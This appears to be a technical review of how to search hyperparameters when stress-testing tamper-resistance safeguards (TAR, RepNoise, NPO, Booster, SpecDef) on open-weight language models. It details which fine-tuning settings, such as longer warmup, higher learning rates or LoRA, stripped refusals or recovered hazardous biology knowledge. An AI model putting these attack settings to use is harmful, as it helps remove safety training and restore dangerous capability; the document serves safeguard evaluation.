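In the valley picture from the first section, suppose the learning rate times the sharpness (ηλ) is 0.05 on the undefended model. The distance from the bottom then halves in about 14 steps. If a safeguard makes the valley ten times flatter, halving takes about 140 steps at the same rate, and a short attack will seem to fail. If the safeguard makes the valley fifty times sharper, ηλ becomes 2.5 and training diverges. The attacker needs a higher rate in the first case and a lower one in the second, so a tester who reuses the old rate would miss both.

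In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) connected this theory to tampering and tried each of five learning rates on a range of defended models. Rosati also led the development of RepNoise. The team fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on hazardous biology and counted the steps until accuracy on WMDP-Bio passed 60%, up to a limit of 510. The table gives averages over three seeds for the undefended model and three safeguards, including NPO, an unlearning method that trains a model away from particular answers.

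| Model | Learning rate 1e-6 | Learning rate 5e-6 | Learning rate 1e-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93 steps | 30 steps | 20 steps |
| RepNoise | Not reached (46.8% at the end) | 40 steps | 30 steps |
| NPO | Not reached (50.6% at the end) | 66 steps | 40 steps |
| TAR | Not reached (30.7% at the end) | 126 steps | 66 steps |

At 1e-6, the attack works on the undefended model, so a tester might accept it as a fair attack. Seven of the nine safeguards applied to Llama would then pass the test, with TAR hardly above chance. At 8e-6, the attack broke all nine within 90 steps on average.

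The range of workable learning rates also varies between base models. *Deep Ignorance* reported that its filtered models resisted more fine-tuning than earlier papers had tried, but cautioned that differences in models, data and attack settings make such comparisons difficult. When Rosati and colleagues attacked one of these filtered models at a learning rate of 1e-5, its accuracy was only 47.6% after 510 steps. At 3e-5, it passed 60% in an average of 126 steps. A rate of 1e-5 was more than enough for every defended Llama, but it was about the lowest that had any effect on the filtered model's unfiltered counterpart.

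*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares attacks at four learning-rate settings. The setting that did best against Booster did worst against Vaccine, an earlier relative of T-Vaccine. The attack success rate ranged from 76.0% to 92.8% against Booster, but only from 66.4% to 69.6% against Vaccine. The differences for Vaccine are small enough to be chance, but a tester who picked the best setting against Vaccine and reused it against Booster would have missed the most damaging attack.

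Some researchers prefer a fixed attack because it treats every method alike. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacks every model with the same learning rate, 1e-5, and the same 50 documents. It argues that a stronger attack would recover more from all of them, so a fixed attack can still rank the models, though it can't measure how robust any of them is. This is a reasonable way to compare methods with little compute, and the claim is suitably narrow. But the ranking is reliable only if stronger settings help the attacker about equally against every model. In the table above, RepNoise held back slightly more knowledge than NPO at 1e-6 but failed sooner at 5e-6. The difference at 1e-6 is within the variation between seeds, so this isn't a firm reversal, but it does show that a lead under one configuration can disappear under another.

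A compromise is to tune the attack on some models and reuse the settings on others. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tried a range of learning rates on models from two older unlearning methods and used the results to choose three rates for its main attacks. Harmful data worked best at rates between 1e-6 and 1e-5, and harmless data between 1e-7 and 1e-6. This saves runs, but if the new method fails in a different range from the older ones, all three rates may miss it.

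### Tuning the safeguard as well as the attack

Safeguards have settings too, and TamperBench's first comparison mostly used the defaults. A developer could fairly object that the attacker got 40 attempts and the defender got one. Researchers had also designed some of the safeguards with a much weaker attacker in mind. Hossain and colleagues therefore tuned two safeguards: Booster, which penalizes the progress one harmful training step would make, and TAR-V, a simplified version of TAR that simulates one attack step instead of 64.

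For this experiment they made a weakened LoRA attack with at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. With the toolkit's batch size of 16 on one GPU, that comes to about 20 harmful examples out of 1,024. They then proceeded as follows on each of the three base models:

1. They searched over 40 runs for the strongest version of the weakened attack on the undefended model.
2. They held that attack fixed, tried 30 settings of the safeguard against it, and kept the setting that left the lowest StrongREJECT score.
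3. They searched again for the best weakened attack and the best full-strength attack on the newly defended model.

Tuning the safeguards helped under the weakened attack, most of all for Booster on Qwen3-8B, where the score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. On Llama-3-8B, Booster's score fell from 0.56 to 0.41, and on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR-V's fell from 0.39 to 0.22. The tuned safeguards also reduced general ability less in five of the six cases. For example, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 8 percentage points instead of 14. Default settings can therefore understate how well a method works, and a benchmark that uses only defaults is somewhat unfair to the method's developers.

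None of this helped against the full-strength attack, under which every combination of base model and safeguard, tuned or not, reached at least 0.82. The limits of 64 steps and 2% harmful data make some sense for a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, because an attacker there has to hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones. Someone with a copy of the weights doesn't have to hide harmful examples and can train for as long as they like.

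The new search in the third step matters because a safeguard can score well against a fixed attack by blocking only that attack's hyperparameters. For example, suppose the fixed attack uses a learning rate of 1e-4. One setting of the safeguard halves the harm at every learning rate. Another makes training diverge above 5e-5 and changes nothing below it. The second setting gets a much better score, near zero, but an attacker can defeat it by lowering the learning rate. The more settings a developer tries against the same attack, the more likely one of them is to score well in this way. The third step tested whether Booster's 0.07 was such a result. A fresh search for the weakened attack did not bring the harm back, so the protection seems to be real for an attacker who stays within those limits.

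The second step may have missed the safeguard's best settings because it tested them against an attack tuned on the undefended model, which may not be the strongest attack on a given defended version. A setting that looked worse in that step might have held up better after a new search. Searching again for each of the 30 settings would have avoided this problem, but at 40 runs per search it would have taken 1,200 attack runs for each pair of base model and safeguard, instead of 30.

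### Safeguards that held up better

A few other results are more favourable to safeguards than TamperBench's. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) attacked six safeguards on four base models, using the same three learning rates throughout instead of a separate search for each model. It trained for 3,375 steps, longer than any TamperBench run. Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs on defended models, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

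The exception was a safeguard called VAA on Zephyr-7B-β, where the harmfulness score never went above 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. VAA trains the model to keep refusing when its weights change slightly, with extra attention to the examples it handles worst. It also lowered Zephyr's average accuracy on four general tests to 42.5% before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, harmfulness reached 0.363. Zloczower and colleagues used one seed per learning rate and one set of training data, so the Zephyr result is worth testing with a proper search but is not yet evidence that VAA would survive one.

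Rosati and colleagues did test a safeguard of their own, SpecDef, at several learning rates. SpecDef greatly enlarges some of the numbers that govern how strongly a layer responds to its input, then adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. The model's answers hardly change, but the loss becomes so sharp that ordinary learning rates make training diverge. With a large enough multiplier, attacks on an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B failed at all five rates tested, from 1e-6 to 3e-5, and three alternative optimizers did not get around the defense. A tester who searched only these settings would have found no successful attack. But the researchers also proved, and demonstrated, that an attacker who understands the method can restore fast training by making the model larger, which takes resources in proportion to the model's size. Searching separately for each model therefore doesn't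 help if the search space leaves out the attack that works.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) provides the clearest contrary result. It searched separately for each model and still found a large benefit. Its method trains on filtered data and, at regular intervals during the original training, takes a step that makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. Glarou and Jaggi used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to about one billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned on medical papers until the model predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

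For each model and seed, Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate that reached this target soonest, and they checked that the next lower and next higher rates did worse. The separate search mattered with the AdamW optimizer, where the best rate was 1e-3 for the defended models and 5e-4 for models with filtering alone. With Muon, a newer optimizer, the best rates were mostly the same. At the largest size, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to defeat the method, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed with filtering alone. The ratio was only about 3 for the smallest model, so the method seems to become more effective with size, at least over this range.

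These findings are compatible with TamperBench's because Hossain and colleagues looked for the most harm an attacker could achieve with up to 1,024 steps, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training the attacker needed. Glarou and Jaggi's attack used 40,960 tokens per step, so 2.09 million tokens is about 51 steps, and 0.10 million is two or three. A test that allowed 1,024 steps and reported only the best final score could rate both models as equally easy to tamper with, even though one took twenty times as much training as the other.

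## Which settings should be searched, and over what ranges?

The evidence is strongest for searching a wide range of learning rates, several warmup lengths, and both short and long attacks, and for searching LoRA and full fine-tuning separately. There is less evidence that the optimizer, batch size or LoRA rank matters much, so a tester with few runs can reasonably fix those three.

The table compares TamperBench's search space with the 26 attacks in TAR's revised biosecurity test.

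| Setting | TamperBench | TAR's revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Any value from 1e-6 to 1e-3 | 2e-6, 2e-5 or 4e-5 |
| Steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 | 500 |
| Schedule | Constant or cosine decay | Constant, or cosine decay with restarts |
| Warmup | Not listed | None or 30 steps |
| Batch size | 16 per GPU | 32, 64 or 128 |
| LoRA rank | 8, 16, 32 or 64 | 16 |
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW, Schedule-Free AdamW, Adadelta or SGD |
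| Prompt format | Plain, instruction and response, or generic chat | Not listed |

Tamirisa and colleagues mostly changed one setting at a time from a default, so none of their attacks combines LoRA with warmup, for instance. TamperBench varies all its settings together. Excluding the learning rate, that gives 36 combinations for full fine-tuning and 144 for LoRA, but each search had only 40 runs. Adding a choice of three warmup lengths would triple both numbers, so including a setting that makes no difference enlarges the search space without improving the attack.

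### Learning rate

Hossain and colleagues sampled learning rates log-uniformly between 1e-6 and 1e-3, meaning that they drew the exponent uniformly between −6 and −3. In 40 random draws, about 13 fall in each tenfold band (1e-6 to 1e-5, 1e-5 to 1e-4, and 1e-4 to 1e-3). Sampling the rate itself uniformly would instead put about 36 of the 40 in the top band, three or four in the middle one, and usually none in the bottom one.

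A log scale makes sense because the learning rate multiplies the size of each step. Raising it from 1e-6 to 2e-6 doubles every step, whereas adding the same 1e-6 to a rate of 5e-4 lengthens the steps by only 0.2%. In the previous section, a rate of 8e-6 broke nine defended versions of Llama, and 3e-5 broke a model trained on filtered data. A log-uniform search would spend about 13 of 40 random draws between 5e-6 and 5e-5, while a uniform one would spend about two there. (These figures assume purely random draws. A guided search like TamperBench's shifts towards the rates that have scored well.)

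TamperBench's highest learning rate is 1,000 times its lowest. Other published tests search much narrower ranges. TAR's highest rate is 20 times its lowest, and RepNoise's is less than three times its lowest. Nearly all of the attacks in TAR's tests used 2e-5 or 4e-5, the two rates used in its training. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varied at learning rates outside its training. The only such rate in their biosecurity test was 2e-6, which is below both training rates, so a tester should search below the training rates as well as above them.

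### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The same learning rate can produce a much smaller change with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Early in full fine-tuning, AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. LoRA adds the product (α/r)BA to a weight matrix, where A and B are small trained matrices, r is the rank, and α is a scaling constant. Common software starts B at zero and fills A with small random numbers, typically around 0.009 in size for a matrix with 4,096 columns. TamperBench and TAR's testers both set α to twice the rank, so α/r is 2.

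After one step, the entries of B have a size of about η. At rank 16, each weight changes by twice the sum of 16 products, some positive and some negative, or about 2 × √16 × 0.009η, which is 0.07η. LoRA's first step therefore moves each weight about one-fourteenth as far as a full fine-tuning step at the same rate. This suggests that the best rate for LoRA will often be several times higher than for full fine-tuning, but it is only a rough guide because the effect on the model also depends on the direction of the change.

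A tester who uses the same one or two learning rates for both methods may therefore run a weak LoRA attack. TAR's revised test used 2e-5 and 4e-5 for both. TamperBench avoids the problem by giving each method its own 40-run search over the full range of rates.

On TAR, however, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning at the same learning rate of 2e-5. This may be because LoRA's first steps are smaller, which could avoid the early loss spike much as a longer warmup does.

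The rank probably matters less than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at TamperBench's four ranks trains between 0.4% and 3.1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. Yet harmful LoRA fine-tuning did almost as well in the benchmark, so training many more parameters added little.

### Warmup and schedule

A longer warmup was part of the change that defeated TAR, but two teams allowed longer warmups for safeguards than for attacks. Hossain and colleagues let warmup vary between 0 and 20% of training when they tuned the TAR-V safeguard. The table of settings for TamperBench's attacks has no row for warmup, although the software supports it. Tamirisa and colleagues tried 0 and 100 warmup steps when they tuned most of the unlearning methods that they compared with TAR, and the best configuration used 100. None of their attacks used more than 30.

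A low learning rate can partly make up for a missing warmup, because it also keeps the first steps small. TamperBench's searches include learning rates down to 1e-6, so they may have found attacks that work this way. But an attack that keeps a low rate throughout makes slower progress and may need more than 1,024 steps.

The range that TamperBench used for TAR-V, warmup over 0–20% of the training steps, would suit attacks too. It includes both the 3% warmup that sometimes failed against TAR and the 10% warmup that worked in all five runs. There is also some evidence that warmup helps against another kind of safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, it made training more stable and attacks slightly more successful on models trained partly on false biology documents.

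The schedule after warmup is less clearly important, since no experiment on TAR separated the effect of the decay from that of the longer warmup. It has only two options, constant and cosine, so including it in the search takes little extra compute. TAR's revised test also included restarts, where the learning rate decays, jumps back to its peak and decays again.

### Number of steps and amount of data

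*Deep Ignorance* lists the longest attack in each of ten earlier papers on recovering hazardous biology knowledge from models with at least a billion parameters. The longest attack was 20 steps or fewer in four of the papers and ranged from 398 to 3,000 steps in the other six. The list gives 500 steps for TAR, based on its revised test, and omits the 5,000-step attacks in the first version.

The 3,000-step attack used a batch size of 1, so it processed less than a twentieth as many examples as the 1,000-step attacks by Qi and colleagues.

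The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* ran for 10,000 steps at a batch size of 16. They made two passes through the hazardous texts, 305 million tokens in total, and took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. The researchers write that they did their best to make their attacks strong. For example, they tried mixing ordinary text into the training data, which did not help. But all four runs on each model, two with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA, used a learning rate of 2e-5, and the plots show the average of the four. If LoRA was weak at that rate, the average understates what full fine-tuning achieved.

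Trying a second learning rate might have been more informative than running thousands of extra steps. When another team attacked one of these filtered models, as the previous section described, the attack failed at a learning rate of 1e-5 but succeeded fairly quickly at 3e-5. The two teams may have used different training texts and test questions, so their results are not directly comparable.

Learning rate and number of steps partly substitute for each other. With AdamW, the furthest a weight can move is roughly the rate times the number of steps, so 1,024 steps at 1e-6 and 16 steps at 6.4e-5 both allow a change of about 0.001. Hossain and colleagues added the longer attacks for models that learn slowly at the chosen rate. Short attacks are also worth keeping in the search, because a long one at a high rate may damage the model so much that it violates the utility constraint.

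A tester using a constant learning rate can test several of these lengths in one run. The first 64 steps of a 1,024-step attack produce the same weights as a 64-step attack with the same seed and data order, so the tester can save and score a copy of the model at step 64. This doesn't work with cosine decay, because at step 64 the learning rate in a 1,024-step attack is still 99% of its peak, while a 64-step attack has lowered it to about zero.

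An attacker can also easily train for more steps. *Deep Ignorance* points out that anyone able to fine-tune for 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to continue for a few thousand more. Good training data may be harder to get. The WMDP texts and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. For hazardous knowledge, a limit on the number of distinct examples may therefore be more realistic than a limit on steps.

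Hossain and colleagues ran two 70-run searches for LoRA attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to see how much extra data helps against refusal training. The best StrongREJECT scores were around 0.63 with 64 harmful examples and around 0.7 with 3,000, so nearly 50 times as much data added about 0.07. General ability fell by a similar amount in both searches. Both scores are lower than those for comparable models in the main benchmark, so only the difference between them is informative. The gain could be much larger against a model that lacks the relevant knowledge, since the attack would then have to teach it the facts.

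### Batch size, optimizer and prompt format

TamperBench's batch size of 16 is per GPU. A tester who copies this setting but trains on four GPUs will have a total batch size of 64 and process four times as many examples in the same number of steps as with one GPU.

Fixing the batch size is reasonable if the range of learning rates is wide. By the rule of thumb in the first section, quadrupling the batch size calls for quadrupling the learning rate. A common variant for Adam uses the square root, so the rate would only double. Either change is small within TamperBench's thousandfold range, but it could matter in a test with only two rates. The results on TAR show no sign that batch size has a large effect, since the best constant-rate attacks succeeded at both 32 and 64.

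Hossain and colleagues tested the choice of optimizer by repeating the 70-run search with 64 examples while also allowing SGD and Adafactor, a relative of Adam that uses less memory. They found no stronger attack, and the best configurations still used AdamW. They therefore consider AdamW a reasonable default, though they tested only one undefended model. SGD usually needs a much higher learning rate than AdamW, so the search may have missed good rates for SGD if the range stayed the same.

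TAR's test has a clearer example of this problem. Tamirisa and colleagues ran the Adadelta optimizer at learning rates of 2e-5 and 4e-5, although its usual rate is 1. The steps were therefore 25,000 to 50,000 times smaller than normal, and these attacks probably barely changed the model, but they still counted towards the average. A tester who adds an optimizer should give it its own range of learning rates and check that it works on an undefended model.

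The evidence that prompt format matters is stronger, since the first released TAR model scored much higher on WMDP-Bio in a chat template than in the standard format. That result concerns the format of the test questions, but an attacker also chooses the format of the training examples. A tester should try several training formats and score each attacked model in the format it was trained on, because an attacker would use it that way.

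### Whether high learning rates are a fair attack

Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise at learning rates from 3e-5 to 8e-5 and acknowledged that higher rates and more data could defeat it. Qi and colleagues point out that this limit was not an explicit part of the threat model, the description of the attacker that a safeguard is supposed to stop. They nevertheless called the range reasonable and mostly stayed within it. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), is harsher, and counts it as a notable limitation that even small changes in learning rate can make RepNoise collapse. (The wording could also refer to the learning rate that developers use when they apply the method.)

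Some upper limit on the learning rate is justified, because a high enough rate makes any model useless, even to an attacker. Ordinary users might also choose the rates in the RepNoise tests. Rosati and colleagues used 8e-5, their highest attack rate, to show that people could still fine-tune the defended model for harmless tasks. Resistance at those rates therefore has some value against accidental damage.

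The range is hard to justify as a limit on a deliberate attacker, though. The RepNoise paper defines a viable defense as one that makes the attacker need more training steps than their budget allows. A higher learning rate takes no extra compute per step and often reduces the number of steps needed. By that definition, an attack at 1e-4 should count unless it ruins the model.

Results in the same paper show how much the upper limit can matter. The table gives harmfulness after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Security Vectors is a method for developers who still control the fine-tuning process.

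| Model | Learning rate 3e-5 | Learning rate 6e-5 | Learning rate 8e-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Security Vectors | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

If the search had stopped at a learning rate of 3e-5, Security Vectors would have looked at least as good as RepNoise. The change was even sharper in a second experiment, where the attacks trained the model to write toxic text. A version of RepNoise without the noise term had a toxicity score of 0.00 at 3e-5 and 0.77 at 6e-5.

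RepNoise has also failed at lower learning rates than its developers tested. Tamirisa and colleagues attacked it five times with a set of 541 harmful conversations, using learning rates of 1e-5 or 2e-5 in four attacks and 4e-5 in the fifth. The success rate of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts rose from 18.8% to an average of 74.5%. The training data also differed from the developers', and RepNoise is known to be weak against unfamiliar data, so the learning rate may not be the cause. But a tester could not have found this failure by only raising the learning rate.

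A search can fairly leave out settings that the attacker can't use, as long as the claim of tamper resistance includes that limit. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can set the learning rate itself, and then needs to test only the rates it allows. Anyone with a copy of the weights can change the learning rate, add warmup or switch to LoRA, but may still have limited computing power or data. TAR's threat model assumes an attacker with limited computing power, which is a sensible kind of limit, although 500 steps is a very small budget.

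Qi and colleagues argue that developers should state which tools an attacker may use and then search that whole space extensively. By this standard, LoRA's success against TAR counts as a failure of the safeguard, unless the developers exclude LoRA from their claim. An exclusion is most misleading when testers know an attack setting works and leave it out of the headline result. RepNoise's developers disclosed the problem with high learning rates, but in a footnote and the limitations section rather than in the abstract.

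A better way to set the upper limit is to raise the learning rate until the attacked model fails the utility constraint. The tester should do this separately for each defended model, because if a safeguard flattens the loss, as in one of the valley examples in the previous section, the attack may need a rate that would ruin the undefended model.

### When the best run is at the end of a range

If the strongest attack lies at either end of a range, the tester should extend the range in that direction and search again. In the table above, RepNoise's harmfulness is highest at 8e-5, the top of its range. The increase from 0.08 to 0.11 is small and could be chance, but the tester should still have tried 1.6e-4 and then 3.2e-4, continuing until the attacks got weaker or ruined the model. The DETER researchers did something similar when they checked the learning rates on either side of their best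 one.

The numbers of training steps and examples have no natural upper limit, and scores may keep rising slowly as the tester adds more. The tester will eventually have to stop because of cost, and should report the stopping point as a limit on the claim. For instance, if the best attack used the maximum of 1,024 steps, the result is little evidence of how the model would resist an attacker who trains for 5,000.

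One lucky seed can put the best run at the end of a range, so it helps to look at the top five or so runs. If most of them are near the same end, extending the range past that end is probably worthwhile. If they are spread out, repeating the best run with new seeds may be more useful.

A best run in the middle of every range is some evidence that the search space was wide enough, but it isn't proof. The search may have missed a second group of good configurations, and the rule doesn't cover settings that the tester never varied. Against TAR, a search could have found its best learning rate, batch size and number of steps well inside their ranges and still missed the longer warmup.

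## Does grid, random or guided search find strong attacks soonest?

Random sampling is the safest starting point when a tester varies several settings at once. Guided search, which uses earlier results to choose the next configuration, can then find stronger attacks in fewer runs, though it may help least against the strongest safeguards. A full grid makes sense for one or two settings. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary machine learning, where the aim is an accurate model rather than a successful attack. Hossain and colleagues used guided search throughout TamperBench but reported no comparison with random sampling, so we can't tell from their results how much the guidance helped.

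### Changing one setting at a time

A tester can start from a default attack and change one setting while holding the rest fixed. This makes the results easy to interpret. If the default keeps failing and the same attack with LoRA keeps succeeding, LoRA made the difference. The method also requires few configurations, since a new setting with three options adds only two.

TAR's revised biosecurity test is mostly of this kind. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the source of the training text (four options), the optimizer (four), the learning rate (three), the schedule (three), the batch size (three), and whether the attack used full fine-tuning or LoRA. These options allow 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 864 combinations, and the test's 26 attacks cover 3% of them. The table sorts the combinations by how many settings differ from the first attack on the list, which uses full fine-tuning on a forget set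 with AdamW, a learning rate of 2e-5, no warmup and a batch size of 64.

| Settings changed from the first attack | Possible combinations | Combinations in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 13 | 13 |
| Two | 69 | 12 |
| Three or more | 781 | 0 |

All 12 attacks with two changes include a change of learning rate. In effect, the researchers ran the same list of single changes twice, at learning rates of 2e-5 and 4e-5, and added two attacks at 2e-6.

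Changing one setting at a time works if each setting has a separate effect, but it can miss an attack that needs two changes together. Suppose the default attack leaves accuracy on hazardous questions at 27%. A higher learning rate alone makes training diverge and leaves accuracy at 25%. A longer warmup alone makes no difference, because the original learning rate was not too high. Together, the two changes raise accuracy to 65%, but a tester who tries them only separately will conclude that neither helps.

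TAR's test could miss such attacks. It includes some attacks that train on the retain set and others that use warmup, but none that do both. Qi and colleagues later succeeded with a retain-set attack that combined the two and used a longer warmup.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 combinations with three seeds each, for a total of 78 runs. Running all 864 combinations the same way would take 2,592 runs and still miss the 100-step warmup, which is not among the options.

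A random draw of 26 attacks from the same 864 would include, on average, 23 or 24 that differ from the default in at least three settings and 13 that use LoRA, compared with two LoRA attacks in the published list. But half of the draw would also use Adadelta or SGD, at learning rates that are probably far too low for either, compared with only four attacks in the published list. Because a poor option affects a much larger share of runs in a random sample than in a one-at-a-time test, a tester who plans to sample at random should first remove options that don't work even on an undefended model.

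### Grid search and random search

A grid tries every combination of a fixed set of values. The case for random sampling instead goes back to Bergstra and Bengio's *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2012), and is based on the observation that a few settings usually matter much more than the others. Suppose the learning rate matters a great deal and the LoRA rank hardly at all. A 5 by 5 grid takes 25 runs but tries only five learning rates, each with five different ranks, while 25 random runs try 25 learning rates.

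The difference between grid and random search can decide whether an attack succeeds. Five learning rates evenly spaced on a log scale from 1e-6 to 1e-3 are 1e-6, 5.6e-6, 3.2e-5, 1.8e-4 and 1e-3. If only rates between 7e-6 and 2.5e-5 work against a safeguard, all 25 runs in a grid using those five rates will fail. If 25 runs instead draw their rates at random from the same log scale, four or five on average will fall in the range that works.

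Adding an unimportant setting to a grid multiplies the number of runs without testing more values of the important settings. TamperBench's LoRA search has 144 combinations of settings besides the learning rate, so a full grid with ten learning rates would take 1,440 runs for one attack on one model. A random search would try 40 different learning rates in 40 runs.

Bergstra and Bengio tested the argument on small neural networks that classified images, and compared their results with an earlier study that used grids and manual tuning. Random search found networks as good or better in a small fraction of the computing time. On deep belief networks with 32 settings to choose, random search matched a careful combination of manual and grid search on four of seven data sets, beat it on one, and did worse on two. An expert's judgement can therefore still beat random search when there are many settings.

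A tester who knew which settings mattered could build an efficient grid around them, but Bergstra and Bengio found that the important settings differed even between fairly similar data sets. They probably differ between safeguards too. RepNoise's developers knew that a higher learning rate could defeat it, while the attack that most reliably defeated TAR kept the same peak rate and changed the schedule. A grid that suits one of these safeguards could easily be wrong for the other.

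Random sampling only has this advantage for settings that can take many values. If a tester draws at random from TAR's list of options, every run will have one of the same three learning rates. To get the advantage, the tester has to replace the list with a range. For example, drawing the warmup length evenly from 0 to 200 steps in a 1,000-step attack would give about half the runs a warmup of 100 steps or more, even if the tester had no reason to suspect that warmup mattered.

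Random runs are also convenient because they are independent. A tester can add ten more at any time, or lose a few to a broken machine, and still have a random sample. Stopping a grid halfway may leave a whole region of the search space untested.

A grid is still a good choice for tuning a single setting. If seven learning rates are evenly spaced on a log scale from 1e-6 to 1e-3, each is about 3.2 times the one before. With seven random draws over the same range, the largest gap averages about tenfold, which is wide enough to contain all the rates that work. Bergstra and Bengio acknowledge that grids are reliable for one or two settings, where random sampling is slightly less efficient.

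Grids also make models easier to compare. Rosati and colleagues attacked all their defended models at the same five learning rates, so readers could see at which rates each safeguard failed. For a choice with only two options, such as LoRA or full fine-tuning, a tester can search each option separately, as Hossain and colleagues did, instead of letting chance decide how many trials each one gets.

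### How guided search chooses the next attack

Grid and random searches don't use the results of earlier runs. If the first ten attacks show that every learning rate above 1e-4 ruins the model, a random search will keep trying such rates, while a guided search will mostly avoid them.

The tree-structured Parzen estimator, or TPE, is a widely used method of guided search that dates from 2011. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, describes it in detail. Applied to a tampering test, it works as follows:

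1. The tester runs a few attacks with random configurations. The default in Optuna, the software library used in TamperBench, is ten.
2. The software ranks the finished runs by score and splits them into a small better group and a large worse group. If the better group is the top 15%, as in the original version, it has three members after 20 runs.
3. It estimates how densely each group covers each part of the search space. To do this, it places a smooth bump at every configuration in the group and adds a flat layer over the whole space. This gives two density curves, l(x) for the better group and g(x) for the worse one.
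4. It draws some candidate configurations from l(x), 24 by default in Optuna, and picks the one with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x).
5. The tester runs that attack, adds its score to the list, and returns to step 2.

Suppose the three best of 20 runs had learning rates of 1e-5, 2e-5 and 4e-5, and the other 17 were spread over the whole range. The ratio is high near 2e-5 and low near 5e-4, so the next run will probably use a rate near 2e-5. If several more runs there are mediocre, they join the worse group, g(x) rises in that region, and the search moves elsewhere. The flat layer ensures that the search can still try untested regions. It can have the same weight as one run, so with three runs in the better group it would supply about a quarter of the candidates.

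Hossain and colleagues call their method single-objective Bayesian optimization, a general name for searches that model earlier results to choose the next trial, but they do not name the algorithm. It was probably TPE, the documented default in Optuna when a search has a single score to maximize. If they also kept the default of ten random runs, earlier results could have guided at most 30 of the 40 runs in each search.

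TPE has a good record in ordinary machine learning. According to Watanabe, it helped teams win several data-science competitions, including a 2022 contest on choosing settings for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, says TPE naturally handles settings that exist only under certain conditions. LoRA rank, for example, has no meaning in full fine-tuning. But competition wins don't show how many runs TPE would save in a tampering test, where most configurations may score about the same.

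People can also guide a search, and *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, which introduced TPE, acknowledges that they can be very efficient when only a few trials are possible. For example, Qi and colleagues designed the long-warmup attack on TAR after studying loss curves. TPE uses only the score of each finished run, so it could have reached the same schedule only by trying longer warmups and getting better scores. However, Bergstra and Bengio point out that manual search is hard for other people to reproduce.

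### Where guidance can mislead

TPE tends to keep searching near its best results, so it can settle on a fairly good region before it finds the best one. Watanabe illustrates this with a mathematical test function with several separate valleys. After 50 trials, neither of two versions of TPE had tried a point near the lowest valley. The version that shrinks the better group's share as trials accumulate found it after about 100 trials, while the version with a fixed share needed about 500. The trial counts depend on the function, but TamperBench's searches had only 40 runs each.

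When there is enough compute for a long search, Watanabe recommends several independent TPE searches. Two searches of 20 runs are less likely to get stuck in one place than a single search of 40. But they include fewer guided runs, since ten of the 20 runs in each would be random under Optuna's default.

Interactions between settings cause another difficulty. The review *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020) reports that TPE does not model them, and that a different guided method, based on Gaussian processes, does better when they are strong. Suppose an attack works with either 64 steps at a learning rate of 1e-4 or 1,024 steps at 5e-6. Software that models each setting separately will find that both rates and both lengths often appear among the best runs. It may then combine 1e-4 with 1,024 steps, which ruins the model, or 5e-6 with 64 steps, which barely changes it. If it has seen the two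 working combinations equally often, about half of its proposals will be mismatched.

Newer software partly fixes this. In an older version of Optuna, TPE modelled each setting separately by default, but the current version models them jointly when there is one score to maximize. Hossain and colleagues do not report which version they used, so their searches may have had this weakness. Testers should state the version and the sampling options, because a software update can change the search even if their own code doesn't change.

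TPE has a more basic problem when nearly every attack fails. It always puts some runs in the better group, even if all of them left the model's accuracy near chance. The differences between the two groups are then mostly noise, so TPE concentrates on settings that happened to score a point or two higher. Guided search could therefore help little against an unusually strong safeguard, which is where a tester most needs to find the rare attack that works.

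TamperBench picks each run's attack length from six options, which could make this worse. Against a safeguard that gives way only after 600 steps, just the longest option, 1,024 steps, could succeed. About one time in six, none of the first ten random runs would use that length, and the guided part of the search would begin with nothing but failures. A tester can reduce this risk by fixing the length at its maximum for the first runs, or by scoring partial progress, for example by measuring the model's loss on hazardous text that was not in the training data.

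The search also has to optimize the right objective. TamperBench used Optuna to maximize the StrongREJECT score alone, and discarded attacks that did too much damage to general ability only after the search ended. Without that filter, the highest-scoring full fine-tuning attack on Qwen3-8B reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A guided search tries more configurations like the ones that scored well, so some of the 40 runs may have gone to attacks that the filter would discard anyway. Random sampling doesn't favor such attacks, because earlier scores don't affect which configurations it tries next.

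Optuna can account for such a limit during the search. The tester supplies a number for each run, and any value above zero means the run broke the limit. If the limit is a 10% drop in general ability, a run with a 14% drop would get 4 and one with a 6% drop would get −4. This should direct more of the search towards attacks that leave the model useful.

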